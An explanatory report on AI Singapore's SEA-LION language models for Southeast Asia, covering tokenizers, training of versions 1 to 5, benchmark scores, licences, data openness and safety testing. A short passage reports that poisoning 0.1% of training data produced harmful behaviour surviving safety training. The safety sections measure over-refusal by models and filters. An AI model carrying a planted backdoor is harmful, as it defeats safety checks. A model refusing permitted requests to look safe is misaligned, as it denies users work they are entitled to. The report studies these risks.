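# SEA-LION: Singapore's language models for Southeast Asia, and A*STAR's part in them

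## What SEA-LION is and how its first versions were built

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of large language models for the languages of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore and funded by the country's National Research Foundation, develops the models. Its products team has released them since late 2023 for anyone to download. SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million national effort, under which A\*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, develops a separate family of speech-and-text models.

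AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch and built every later version on another organisation's model. Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* therefore describes SEA-LION as a regional layer on top of global open models.

The case for the project in 2023 was that the leading models had been trained on too little Southeast Asian data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Computer Weekly, in *Sea-Lion explained*, that only 0.5% of the training data of Llama 2, Meta's open model of the time, was Southeast Asian, while the region has more than 600 million people. People who wrote to such models in Thai or Indonesian usually got gibberish in English back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore builds ChatGPT-alike to better represent Southeast Asian languages, cultures*. Teo also told the paper that the Western models had "a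 very particular West Coast American bias".

Since then the language gap has nearly closed for the strongest models but stayed wide for some small ones. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in twelve Southeast Asian languages. On school mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% in English and 96.4% across the eight languages it classes as low-resource, meaning little digital text exists in them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell from 93.2% to 36.2%. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so newer small models may do better. Still, small models are the ones a company or ministry can afford to run on its own machines, and the early SEA-LION models were all small.

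### How a language model is trained

A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model stores a row of learned values, called an embedding, for each entry in the vocabulary.

Pre-training is the long and expensive stage. The training program feeds the model hundreds of billions of tokens or more. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning ability through this process alone.

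Continued pre-training takes a finished model and trains it in the same way on more text, in this case mostly regional text. The new training can overwrite older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so teams usually mix in some of the old kind of material to limit it. In post-training, the last stage, the developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers, and often on comparisons between better and worse answers, until it behaves as an assistant. If the developers then publish the parameters, the model has open weights, whether or not they also publish the data and code.

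### What a poor tokenizer costs

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens. Tamil and Khmer letters are rare in such a sample, so few of them get joined, and words in those scripts stay split into small pieces.

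OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists token counts for a two-sentence greeting in which the model gives its name and says that it is nice to meet you. OpenAI's older tokenizer used 27 tokens for the greeting in English and 116 in Tamil, more than four times as many. The newer tokenizer used 24 in English and 35 in Tamil. So the problem comes almost entirely from how developers build the tokenizer rather than from the Tamil language.

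The fragments matter because nearly everything about a language model scales with tokens. Commercial services commonly charge by the token, so the Tamil speaker would have paid four times the price. Longer sequences also take longer to process. And every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can handle at once. A window of 2,048 tokens, the size that SEA-LION's first version had, would hold the English greeting 75 times and the Tamil one 17 times under the older tokenizer. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) has a harsher case from India: the 2,048-token window of one small model, TinyLlama, holds 1,528 words of English and 91 of Kannada. (Kannada packs more meaning into a word than English does, so a count in words overstates the loss somewhat.)

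Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured the effect across about 200 languages by counting the tokens in the same 2,000 sentences in each. With the tokenizer of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, Vietnamese needed 2.45 times as many tokens as English, and Burmese needed 11.7 times as many. They concluded that only training a new model from scratch with a fairer tokenizer would address price, speed and context together.

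Larger vocabularies have since helped. According to *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026), Thai needs 4.6 to 8.3 times as many tokens as English with the older English-centred tokenizers of GPT-2, Falcon and GPT-NeoX, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as many with those of Google's Gemma and the multilingual model XLM-R. Larger vocabularies also use more memory. Someone who uses Gemma or XLM-R only for Thai and English still has to load the embeddings for every other language, and 35 to 52% of the embedding rows go unused.

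### Version 1: training from scratch

AI Singapore took the approach that Petrov and colleagues recommended. It built its own tokenizer, SEABPETokenizer, by running byte-pair encoding over 20 million lines sampled from its training data, and gave it a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with Llama 2's 32,000. AI Singapore said that existing tokenizers were often English-centric and that it had tried several options before choosing this one. Version 1 came in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the larger model, each token's embedding has 4,096 values, so the vocabulary accounts for about a billion parameters, roughly a seventh of the model.

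The rest of the design came from MPT (MosaicML Pretrained Transformer), an open architecture from the American company MosaicML. The team was still editing the larger model's description on 31 October 2023, according to the page history of AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b* (2023), and gives December 2023 as the model's release date. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Alibaba's SeaLLM appeared within days of that release. Alibaba had instead adapted an existing model, Llama 2.

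The model card, the data sheet that accompanies AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b*, lists eleven languages: English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao. AI Singapore often calls these the region's languages, and English, Chinese and Tamil are official languages of Singapore. But it makes sense to exclude English and Chinese when judging how regional the training text was.

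The team trained the models on 980 billion tokens. English web text made up 58% and Chinese web text 9%. Text in the other nine languages came to 128 billion tokens, or 13%, slightly less than the 14% that was computer code and its documentation. Half of the regional text was Vietnamese. The team had so little text in most of the other regional languages that it trained on the same text four times.

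| Language | Distinct text (billion tokens) | Passes | Total in training (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 63.4 | 1 | 63.4 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 2 | 21.6 |
| Indonesian | 3.68 | 4 | 14.7 |
| Tamil | 2.55 | 4 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 1.32 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Burmese | 1.2 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Khmer | 0.97 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Malay | 0.72 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Lao | 0.27 | 4 | 1.1 |

Teo compared the 13% with Llama 2's 0.5% and spoke of "26 times more". This is a ratio of shares, so it does not mean that SEA-LION was trained on 26 times as much regional text. The amounts of Lao and Malay text were tiny by the standards of the field.

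AI Singapore named the corpus SEA-LION-Pile. The published part, now called *SEA-PILE-v1*, covers the ten languages other than English and comes from mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages. Teo told Computer Weekly that much of the raw web text was poor, full of machine translation and keywords planted for search engines, so the team had to clean it first.

Teo also gave a legal reason for starting from scratch. Computer Weekly reported that AI Singapore wanted a model people could use without worrying about copyright, so it avoided Llama 2, whose sources Meta had not disclosed, and used only non-copyrighted data. The claim about non-copyrighted data is hard to accept as stated, because the same article names Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, as the main source, and most web pages are under copyright whether or not they carry a notice. AI Singapore could fairly claim to have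 listed its sources, unlike Meta.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 22 days on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, according to its model card (26 days was reported in Computer Weekly). The model was weak in general knowledge. It scored 26.87% on MMLU, an English-language exam with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%.

Post-training made the model more useful, at least in Indonesian. For the January 2024 version, the team used thousands of instruction pairs in English and Indonesian and fewer in other regional languages. NVIDIA's *sea-lion-7b-instruct* reprints the developer's own results for Indonesian, which are now out of date. The model scored 91 to GPT-4's 74 on judging whether a text was positive or negative, 68 to 74 on answering questions about a passage, and 61 to 96 on picking the more likely cause or effect of an event. The 7-billion-parameter chat version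 of Llama 2 scored zero on that last task, but only answers in the right language counted, so the zero may reflect replies in English more than failures of reasoning.

Training on regional text may also have given SEA-LION regional biases. The South China Morning Post found that, when asked about Indonesia's former president Suharto, Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record, while SEA-LION focused mostly on his achievements. One prompt is thin evidence of a general bias, but the result fits what critics told the newspaper they feared, that a model trained on text from countries with tight press controls would reflect those controls.

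### Version 2: adapting Llama 3

In 2024 AI Singapore stopped training its models from scratch. It built version 2 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already pre-trained and post-trained. The team continued its pre-training on 48 billion tokens, according to the model card of AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B*. A third of these were English text and code, and the rest were Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, with 8 billion tokens each. The team then did further post-training to produce a version that followed instructions in those four languages and English.

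At the time, AI Singapore (2024) explained briefly that continued pre-training of good open models "might be more sustainable over the longer run". As summarised in SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025), Teo said in a December 2025 talk that training from scratch had been a first bet to prove that local data made a difference, and that building on the best open models cut costs and reduced catastrophic forgetting. The point about forgetting is puzzling, at least in this summary, because a model trained from scratch has no earlier skills to lose. Perhaps Teo meant that continued pre-training kept Llama's general abilities while adding regional ones.

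Version 1's larger model used about 135,000 chip-hours (256 chips for 22 days). The continued pre-training of version 2 used about 3,100 (64 of NVIDIA's faster H100 chips for two days), since Meta had already paid for Llama 3's original training. A publicly funded team whose own model had scored near chance on MMLU would have struggled to justify using forty times the chip-hours to build a weaker model than one it could download for free. Version 2 also inherited a context window of 8,192 tokens, four times the old one. AI Singapore reported that version 2 beat the original Llama 3 in both regional and general ability.

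The list of supported languages, however, shrank from eleven to five. It lost Chinese, Malay, Filipino, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, the last three of which were among the languages that global models handled worst. AI Singapore had rejected Llama 2 because Meta did not publish a list of its sources, but it accepted Llama 3 even though Meta did not publish one for that model either. Meta's licence also replaced the permissive MIT licence of version 1.

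Version 2 also drops the custom tokenizer and uses Llama 3's unchanged. A team might keep an inherited tokenizer for practical reasons. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* explains that training a new one requires a complete pre-training run, which loses the savings of starting from an existing model. Adding tokens to the existing vocabulary requires less training, but each new token needs an embedding that the model has never used. One family of Thai models had an extended vocabulary in its first version, but *Typhoon 2* (2024) decides against it, citing findings that the extra tokens could lower overall quality even though they made text generation more efficient.

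AI Singapore has accepted that compromise ever since, and how much it matters depends on the base model's tokenizer. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that the tokenizer inherited from NVIDIA splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did, and that more training data cannot fully make up for this. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma suits the region's languages much better, which is one reason the team chose Gemma as a base for version 3.

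## How versions 3 to 4.8 adapt existing models, and what the tests show

Most of what is known about the quality of the later SEA-LION models comes from SEA-HELM (Southeast Asian Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), AI Singapore's test suite and public leaderboard. It covers standard language tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, chat abilities such as following instructions, and grammar, culture and safety.

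AI Singapore tries to avoid tests machine-translated from English, since these tend to keep English phrasing and foreign subject matter. Native speakers write the tasks where possible, and otherwise translate and localise existing ones. One set of questions, Kalahi, describes situations a Filipino might face and checks whether the model picks a response that fits Filipino culture.

The scores are not raw percentages. SEA-HELM subtracts what a model would get by guessing and rescales the rest:

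score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

On questions with four options, a model that gets 55% right therefore scores 40. Version 1's 26.87% on MMLU would become about 2.5 on the same scale. SEA-HELM then averages the task scores within each language and averages the results across languages, so Burmese counts as much as Indonesian. On the instruction-following tasks, a correct answer in the wrong language counts as a failure, according to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's model card for a 2026 version.

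In 2026 AI Singapore added Malay and Burmese to its tests, which already covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. There are still no tests for Khmer or Lao. In the same year, AI Singapore began running each model eight times and averaging the results, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The tasks have also changed, so a score from 2025 is not comparable with one from late 2026.

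The team that builds SEA-LION also runs SEA-HELM. The evaluation code is public, so others can repeat the tests, but AI Singapore chooses the tasks and how much each one counts.

### Version 3: more regional text, then tuning and merging

For version 3, AI Singapore adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 9B. It chose the 9-billion-parameter Gemma partly because many organisations in the region cannot afford to run much larger models, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

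*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model went through continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, about four times as many as version 2. Regional text made up 55% (110 billion tokens), English 25% (50 billion) and computer code 20% (40 billion). The team chose these shares after small trials of 10 billion tokens each. The regional share appears to include Chinese.

Some of the regional text came from a new corpus, SEA-LION-Pile v2. The team built it from the raw pages of Common Crawl, whereas for version 1 it had used a ready-made collection. It used a language classifier to find pages in Chinese and nine regional languages, then extracted their main text with a program called Trafilatura. The continued pre-training took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma on 64 H100 chips, or roughly 9,200 and 15,400 chip-hours, a small fraction of version 1's total.

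Version 3's post-training began with two rounds of instruction tuning. The first used 9.5 million pairs of instructions and answers, mostly in English and mostly about reasoning, mathematics and code. The second used 7.3 million pairs from SEA-Instruct, AI Singapore's own collection. Native speakers wrote some of SEA-Instruct, but Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B generated about 5 million of the pairs in regional languages such as Thai and Indonesian.

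The next step was preference training with a method called SimPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. It raises the better answer's average probability per token until it exceeds the worse answer's by a set margin.

In between, the team merged models. Merging works on models that share a design and a common ancestor. In its simplest form, it subtracts the ancestor's weights from those of each trained model, which leaves only the changes that training made, and adds a weighted sum of the changes back to the ancestor:

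merged = ancestor + w₁ × (model₁ − ancestor) + w₂ × (model₂ − ancestor) + …

This takes almost no computation, since it involves no further training. The team used it mainly to recover skills that one stage of training had damaged. The Llama model's scores show why that was necessary. The chat column below is the mean of the Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai results on SEA-HELM's conversation test, which the overall average excludes.

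| Stage of the Llama model | Reported average | Tamil tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.48 | 15.40 | 56.1 |
| After English instruction tuning | 50.76 | 27.53 | 45.2 |
| After regional instruction tuning | 59.49 | 44.80 | 50.5 |
| Merge of the team's own models | 59.36 | 46.63 | 53.8 |
| Merge with other Llama-based models | 58.01 | 35.40 | 58.2 |
| After preference training | 51.30 | 26.40 | 65.9 |
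| Final merge | 61.84 | 43.61 | 65.4 |

The tiny drop at the first merge is probably an error in the averages, because none of the individual scores fell. At the second merge, the team added three other models, including the original Llama 3.1, to restore conversational ability. Chat improved, but Tamil fell by 11 points. The original Llama was very weak in Tamil, so its weights probably diluted what the regional training had added.

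The large fall in the average score after preference training has a similar explanation. Ng and colleagues deliberately put conversation first at this stage. The model gave longer and more helpful replies, which raised its chat score by almost 8 points, but it did worse on tasks that call for a short, exact answer, and only those tasks count towards the average. The final merge combined the models from before and after preference training on top of the original Llama, and kept most of the strengths of both.

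The team chose which models to merge partly by how well they performed. If it measured performance on SEA-HELM, the final scores slightly overstate how good the models are.

### How much version 3 improved on its base models

The reported averages rose from 41.48 to 61.84 for the Llama version and from 55.33 to 69.35 for the Gemma version. But the averages for the original models are inconsistent with the individual scores that Ng and colleagues publish beside them. Across the seven non-chat scores, the original Llama has a mean of 54.1 and the model after English instruction tuning has a mean of 54.2, yet their reported averages are nine points apart.

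A plain mean of those seven scores gives smaller but still clear gains, from 54.1 to 66.9 for Llama and from 67.3 to 72.9 for Gemma. On this measure, the original Gemma 2 scored about the same as the finished Llama version of SEA-LION, so choosing a better base model raised the score about as much as all the team's training of Llama.

Both versions beat the other regional models of similar size by a wide margin. Sailor2 8B, from another open project for Southeast Asia, averaged 43.13, and version 3 of Alibaba's SeaLLMs averaged 39.19. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than those two models, at 44.58. Results were closer in chat, where Sailor2 scored 69.76 in Indonesian and 73.94 in Thai, higher than either SEA-LION model.

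Scores on a set of six English benchmarks rose from 27.88 to 30.39 for the Llama version and from 28.86 to 35.43 for the Gemma version. About 4 points of Gemma's 6.6-point gain came from mathematics, where the original model scored only 0.23, probably because the test program could not read the format of its answers.

On FilBench, a Filipino leaderboard from outside AI Singapore, the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION ranks just below Qwen2.5 32B (57.88) and Qwen3 32B (57.65), which are more than three times its size.

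### Versions 3.5 to 4.5 and the move to Qwen

After version 3, AI Singapore released models more often and on a wider range of bases.

| Version | Date | Base model | Method | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), by way of version 3 | Further instruction tuning, for reasoning | English and five regional languages |
| 4 | August 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Continued pre-training, instruction tuning | 500 billion tokens; about 10 million question-answer samples |
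| 4 | November 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Continued pre-training, post-training | About 100 billion tokens |
| 4 (vision) | December 2025 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruction tuning | About 9 million pairs |
| 4 | February 2026 | Apertus 8B | Instruction tuning | 6.4 million pairs |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Distillation and merging | SEA-Instruct, 2026 edition |

Version 3.5 added reasoning, which means the model works through a problem step by step before answering. The larger of its two models was AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3.5-70B-R*. Version 4 could also take images as input. The team based its first release on Gemma 3, which, according to Google DeepMind, already handled images, long documents and many languages, and could call outside software. Featherless AI's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025) puts the continued pre-training at 500 billion tokens, which covered all eleven of SEA-LION's original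 languages. Featherless AI's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT* (2025) shows that the instruction tuning that followed also included Khmer and Lao.

The Qwen version followed three months later. Its continued pre-training was a fifth as long and left out Khmer and Lao, according to Featherless AI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. Computer Weekly reported that the developers put more translation and cross-language tasks into post-training to help the model cope better with informal chat and people who mix languages. The team skipped continued pre-training for the small vision model and used only instruction pairs, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*.

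With version 4.5, the team switched to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger one gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the answer alone because they also show which alternatives were plausible under the stronger model. That model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has almost fifteen times as many parameters as the smaller one. AI Singapore supplied the regional instruction data, but the knowledge in the answers came largely from Alibaba's model, so its mistakes about the region could carry over too.

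The newest SEA-LION model before the November 2025 Qwen release was based on Google's Gemma 3, and the stronger of the two earlier version 3 models was also based on Gemma. Many readers heard only of a switch from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen, as in TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Ho (2026) still described the release that way in July 2026, in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*.

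AI Singapore also adapted models from developers other than Alibaba. In February 2026 it released a version of Apertus, an open Swiss model (Featherless AI, *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT*, 2026). Team member Montalan (2026) announced that version 4.5 was built on Google's small Gemma 4 E2B as well as on Qwen. Version 4.8 uses NVIDIA's Nemotron.

None of the later versions in the table starts from Llama. Besides publishing Qwen3, Alibaba gave technical support for the training through its cloud division, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation, according to TechNode. Qwen3 was an attractive base because Alibaba had already trained it on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The extra regional training added less than 0.3% to that total.

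### Version 4.8: learning from its own answers

AI Singapore developed version 4.8, released in September 2026, with NVIDIA. It comes in two sizes, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller model uses 3 billion and the larger uses 12 billion, so they need much less computation than models of the same size that use all their parameters.

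The team returned to continued pre-training, with 150 billion tokens for the 30B model and 33.5 billion for the 120B. The 30B model took 114 hours on 32 NVIDIA H200 chips and the 120B took 187 hours, because each token takes more computation in a bigger model. This time the team used little ordinary web text and mostly trained on questions and answers, worked reasoning, code, and regional-language texts paired with English translations. It showed the model the translated pairs in both directions, hoping it would link the languages instead of learning each one separately.

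Post-training relied mainly on on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, the student (the model in training) often learns from text that the teacher has written. The trouble is that the student never sees its own mistakes in such text, so it gets no practice in recovering from them. On-policy distillation works the other way round:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, calculates how probable it would have made the possible next tokens.
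3. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The program measures the gap between the two models at each position with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

gap = Σ p(student) × log [p(student) / p(teacher)]

The sum is over possible next tokens, but version 4.8 includes only those that the teacher ranks highest. The gap grows quickly when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. If the student produces a wrong word halfway through a Tamil sentence, the teacher's probabilities show how unlikely that word was and what should follow it.

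The teacher was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters. The student produced more than 100,000 sessions, some single answers and others tasks with several steps. The team mixed in ordinary instruction pairs and finally merged each model with one of NVIDIA's own. This stage took 12 hours for the 30B model and 24 for the 120B.

AI Singapore's SEA-HELM results from September 2026 compare the two models with NVIDIA's originals. NVIDIA has two models at the smaller size, Nemotron 3 Nano and the newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

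| Language | Nano 30B | Lightning 30B | SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 3.79 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 58.69 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 64.34 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 58.76 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 17.23 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 58.66 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
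| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 60.97 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| **Overall** | **46.89** | **46.06** | **51.57** | **49.30** | **63.44** |

The 120B model gained 14 points overall, and about three-fifths of that came from Burmese and Tamil. Indonesian, which NVIDIA's model already handled well, improved by only 2. Some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers rather than improved ability in the languages. SEA-HELM extracts answers automatically from a set format, so a model that often departs from the format scores below its actual ability. This could explain why NVIDIA's 120B model scored lower than the much smaller Nano in Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil.

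The 30B model improved less, scoring 4.7 points above Nano and 5.5 above Lightning. In Thai it was level with Nano, the better of the two, and in Indonesian it was barely ahead. Its gain in Tamil was large but uneven. Compared with Nano, its score on language-understanding tasks rose from 19.38 to 75.26, but its score on reasoning fell from 14.45 to 8.77 and on cultural questions from 10.16 to 3.27.

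The inherited tokenizer probably limited both models because it splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into so many tokens. A training sequence of 8,192 tokens holds only as much Tamil as about 1,600 tokens did with the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. The team left a larger vocabulary for future work. In terms of language, Nemotron is a surprising base model after Gemma, though its low running cost may have appealed to the team.

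The continued pre-training included no dedicated Filipino data, although the later instruction pairs did. Filipino scores still rose, by 4 points in the 120B model, because of either those pairs or what the model learned from related languages.

### Larger models and version 5

AI Singapore compared version 4.8 only with NVIDIA's models. The results show that the training improved Nemotron, but a company cannot use them to choose between version 4.8 and a Qwen or Gemma version of SEA-LION, or a general model with no regional training.

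The best-known ranking claim has a similar gap. TechNode reported that the Qwen version ranked first on SEA-HELM in November 2025 among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. This ranking excludes the largest open models and all closed models, which are likely to be the strongest competition, as Gemini's results in the DeepSEA mathematics test suggest.

Version 5 came out in November 2026. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore* lists five models, three built on Qwen and one each on Nemotron and Gemma. The largest is labelled 397B-A17B, the same as the Alibaba model used as the teacher for version 4.5. It is the first SEA-LION model with more than 200 billion parameters.

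## Licences, safety and use across Southeast Asia

Anyone can download a SEA-LION model, but how they may use it depends mostly on whose model AI Singapore built it from. AI Singapore can license only its own contribution to a model it adapts, so the original developer's conditions still apply.

| Version and base | Terms | What a developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from scratch) | MIT | Almost anything, including commercial use, as long as the licence notice stays attached |
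| 2, 3 and 3.5 on Llama | Meta's Llama licences | Commercial use, but the largest companies (over 700 million monthly users) need Meta's permission, and derived models must carry the Llama name |
| 3 and 4 on Gemma | Google's Gemma terms | Commercial use, but Google's list of prohibited uses applies to every later user |
| 4.5 on Qwen | MIT | Same as version 1 |

Ng and colleagues announced an MIT licence for version 3 in their paper, but the models contain Meta's or Google's weights, and AI Singapore cannot lift those companies' terms. A company that read only the paper could be misled about which terms apply. The Indonesian technology company GoTo later built its own model, *gemma2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-v1-base*, on the Gemma version of SEA-LION, and the model's page still lists its licence as Gemma.

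Most companies could easily meet these conditions, but the conditions rule out particular uses, which an open-source licence in the strict sense cannot do. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open AI models are, describes Gemma 3's terms as restrictive and not open under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard.

Moving to Qwen simplified licensing. Alibaba releases most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and AI Singapore released version 4.5 under MIT. Both licences are permissive. NVIDIA licenses Nemotron on its own terms, so anyone planning to use version 4.8 should read those terms too.

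### Open weights, data and code

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that launched the programme behind SEA-LION, calls the models "fully open-source" in its *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. In *OPENSEAL*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) use a stricter standard, counting a model as fully open only if its developers publish the weights, the training code and all the training data, including the data used to train the base model. They conclude that SEA-LION and the other Southeast Asian models before theirs are only open-weight by this standard.

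AI Singapore has published data as well as model weights, and says it has shared over a trillion tokens of regional text. In one corpus, SEA-PILE-v2, Nguyen and colleagues count about 226 billion tokens across nine languages, from 90 billion in Vietnamese to 0.8 billion in Burmese. Because the corpus is open, they were able to train a comparison model on it.

Other data remains private, and AI Singapore describes its public datasets as subsets of a broader corpus. According to Featherless AI, the Gemma-based version 4 used Tamil news with permission from the news service Seithi. Permission to train on articles does not necessarily include permission to republish them.

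The largest gap in disclosure is the data used to train Qwen3, which AI Singapore cannot release. Even if AI Singapore published everything it had, more than 99% of the text used to train its Qwen3-based model would stay undisclosed. Apertus, the Swiss model that AI Singapore adapted in February 2026, is a better starting point in this respect because its developers released their training code and the means to reconstruct their data.

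Nguyen and colleagues argue that access to training data matters for security. They cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's training data caused harmful behaviour that could survive later safety training. A government that cannot inspect the data cannot directly rule out such poisoning. Open data makes a check possible, but inspecting trillions of tokens would be hard, so there is no guarantee that anyone will do it.

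Their own model, OpenSeal, suggests that a fully open model is affordable to build. They started from OLMo 2, an English model with public training data, and trained it on sentences paired with their translations. This took 180 hours on eight H200 chips and cost less than US$12,000. When translating from English into the region's languages, OpenSeal scored 31.1 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, while the 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION 3.5 scored 25.4. The two models scored about the same on three reasoning tests.

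OpenSeal's training resembled translation more than any other task, and the model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it could not replace SEA-LION as an assistant. Nguyen and colleagues promised to release the data, code and weights on publication. The AI Singapore Programme funded their work, and AI Singapore itself used translated pairs in training version 4.8.

### Who is responsible for safety

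IMDA also describes SEA-LION as "safety-tuned for SEA context", on a page last updated in January 2026. Four months later, AI Singapore warned on the model card for version 4.5 that the model "has not been aligned for safety". AI Singapore had not tested how well the model resists prompts designed to trick it, and told developers to do their own safety training. IMDA was describing the whole family, so it may have had earlier models in mind. But an agency that chose version 4.5 based on IMDA's description would wrongly assume that the safety training had already been done.

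A SEA-LION model without safety training of its own can still be fairly cautious, because it keeps much of what its base model learned. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a mix of harmless and harmful prompts, using other AI models to judge whether the replies were safe. Several of the researchers work at AI Singapore.

| Base model | Safe replies | SEA-LION version | Safe replies |
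|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 3 (9B) | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.9% | 3 (70B) | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.2% | 4 (27B) | 89.2% |

Version 3 scored higher than its base models, while version 4 scored slightly lower than its own. These averages make the models look safer than they are, because many of the prompts were harmless and almost any answer to them would pass. A model can also score well by refusing too often. Tasawong and colleagues measured refusals, but they report identical figures for three different models, which looks like a copying error. It is therefore hard to tell how much of version 3's improvement came from refusing more.

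### What the safety scores measure

The safety score on SEA-HELM measures whether a model can recognise harmful text. In the older test, the model labels a post as clean, abusive or hateful (AI Singapore, 2025). In 2026 AI Singapore added SEA-SafeguardBench, in which the model judges whether a prompt or a reply is safe. A model could correctly label a request for a bomb recipe as unsafe and still answer it.

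SEA-SafeguardBench has three parts. The first contains prompts and replies from English safety tests, which annotators translated and edited. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, places and taboos. The third contains requests for articles or advice promoting things that people in a given country should not do. Filters and general models did far worse on the third part, even in English, because the harm depends on local norms rather than on obviously dangerous words.

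The results for the 120-billion-parameter version 4.8 are uneven:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 55.19 | 49.32 |
| Malay | 21.35 | 34.73 |
| Tamil | 0.00 | 65.55 |
| Thai | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 47.42 | 47.50 |

SEA-HELM sets zero at the level of guessing. If a test has two possible labels, a score of 49 means the model was right about three times in four. On the same assumption, Burmese, at 10, is barely better than guessing. Oddly, Tamil has the highest safety score, though it is one of the model's weakest languages overall. As with the overall scores, much of the gain may come from better-formatted answers. The smaller version 4.8 still scores zero in Burmese and Tamil.

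### Adding a safety filter

Developers who have to handle safety themselves often add a filter, a second model that checks prompts before they reach the main model, or replies before they reach the user. When Tasawong and colleagues used a filter to block harmful prompts to Gemma 3 27B, safe replies rose from 91.5% to 96.8%, but the share of prompts that got an answer rather than a refusal fell from 79.2% to 61.8%. A gentler method did better on balance. The filter flagged suspicious prompts to the model and had harmful replies rewritten, which gave 95.2% safe replies and answers to 69.3% of prompts.

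Much the same team has since built filters for the region. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, used language models, including SEA-LION version 4, to generate 870,000 training examples per language. To label each example, a model scored it ten times from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Averages below 0.33 counted as safe, those above 0.66 as harmful, and those in between as sensitive. Native speakers checked a sample and found about 8% of it poor in both writing and labelling, mostly in Burmese.

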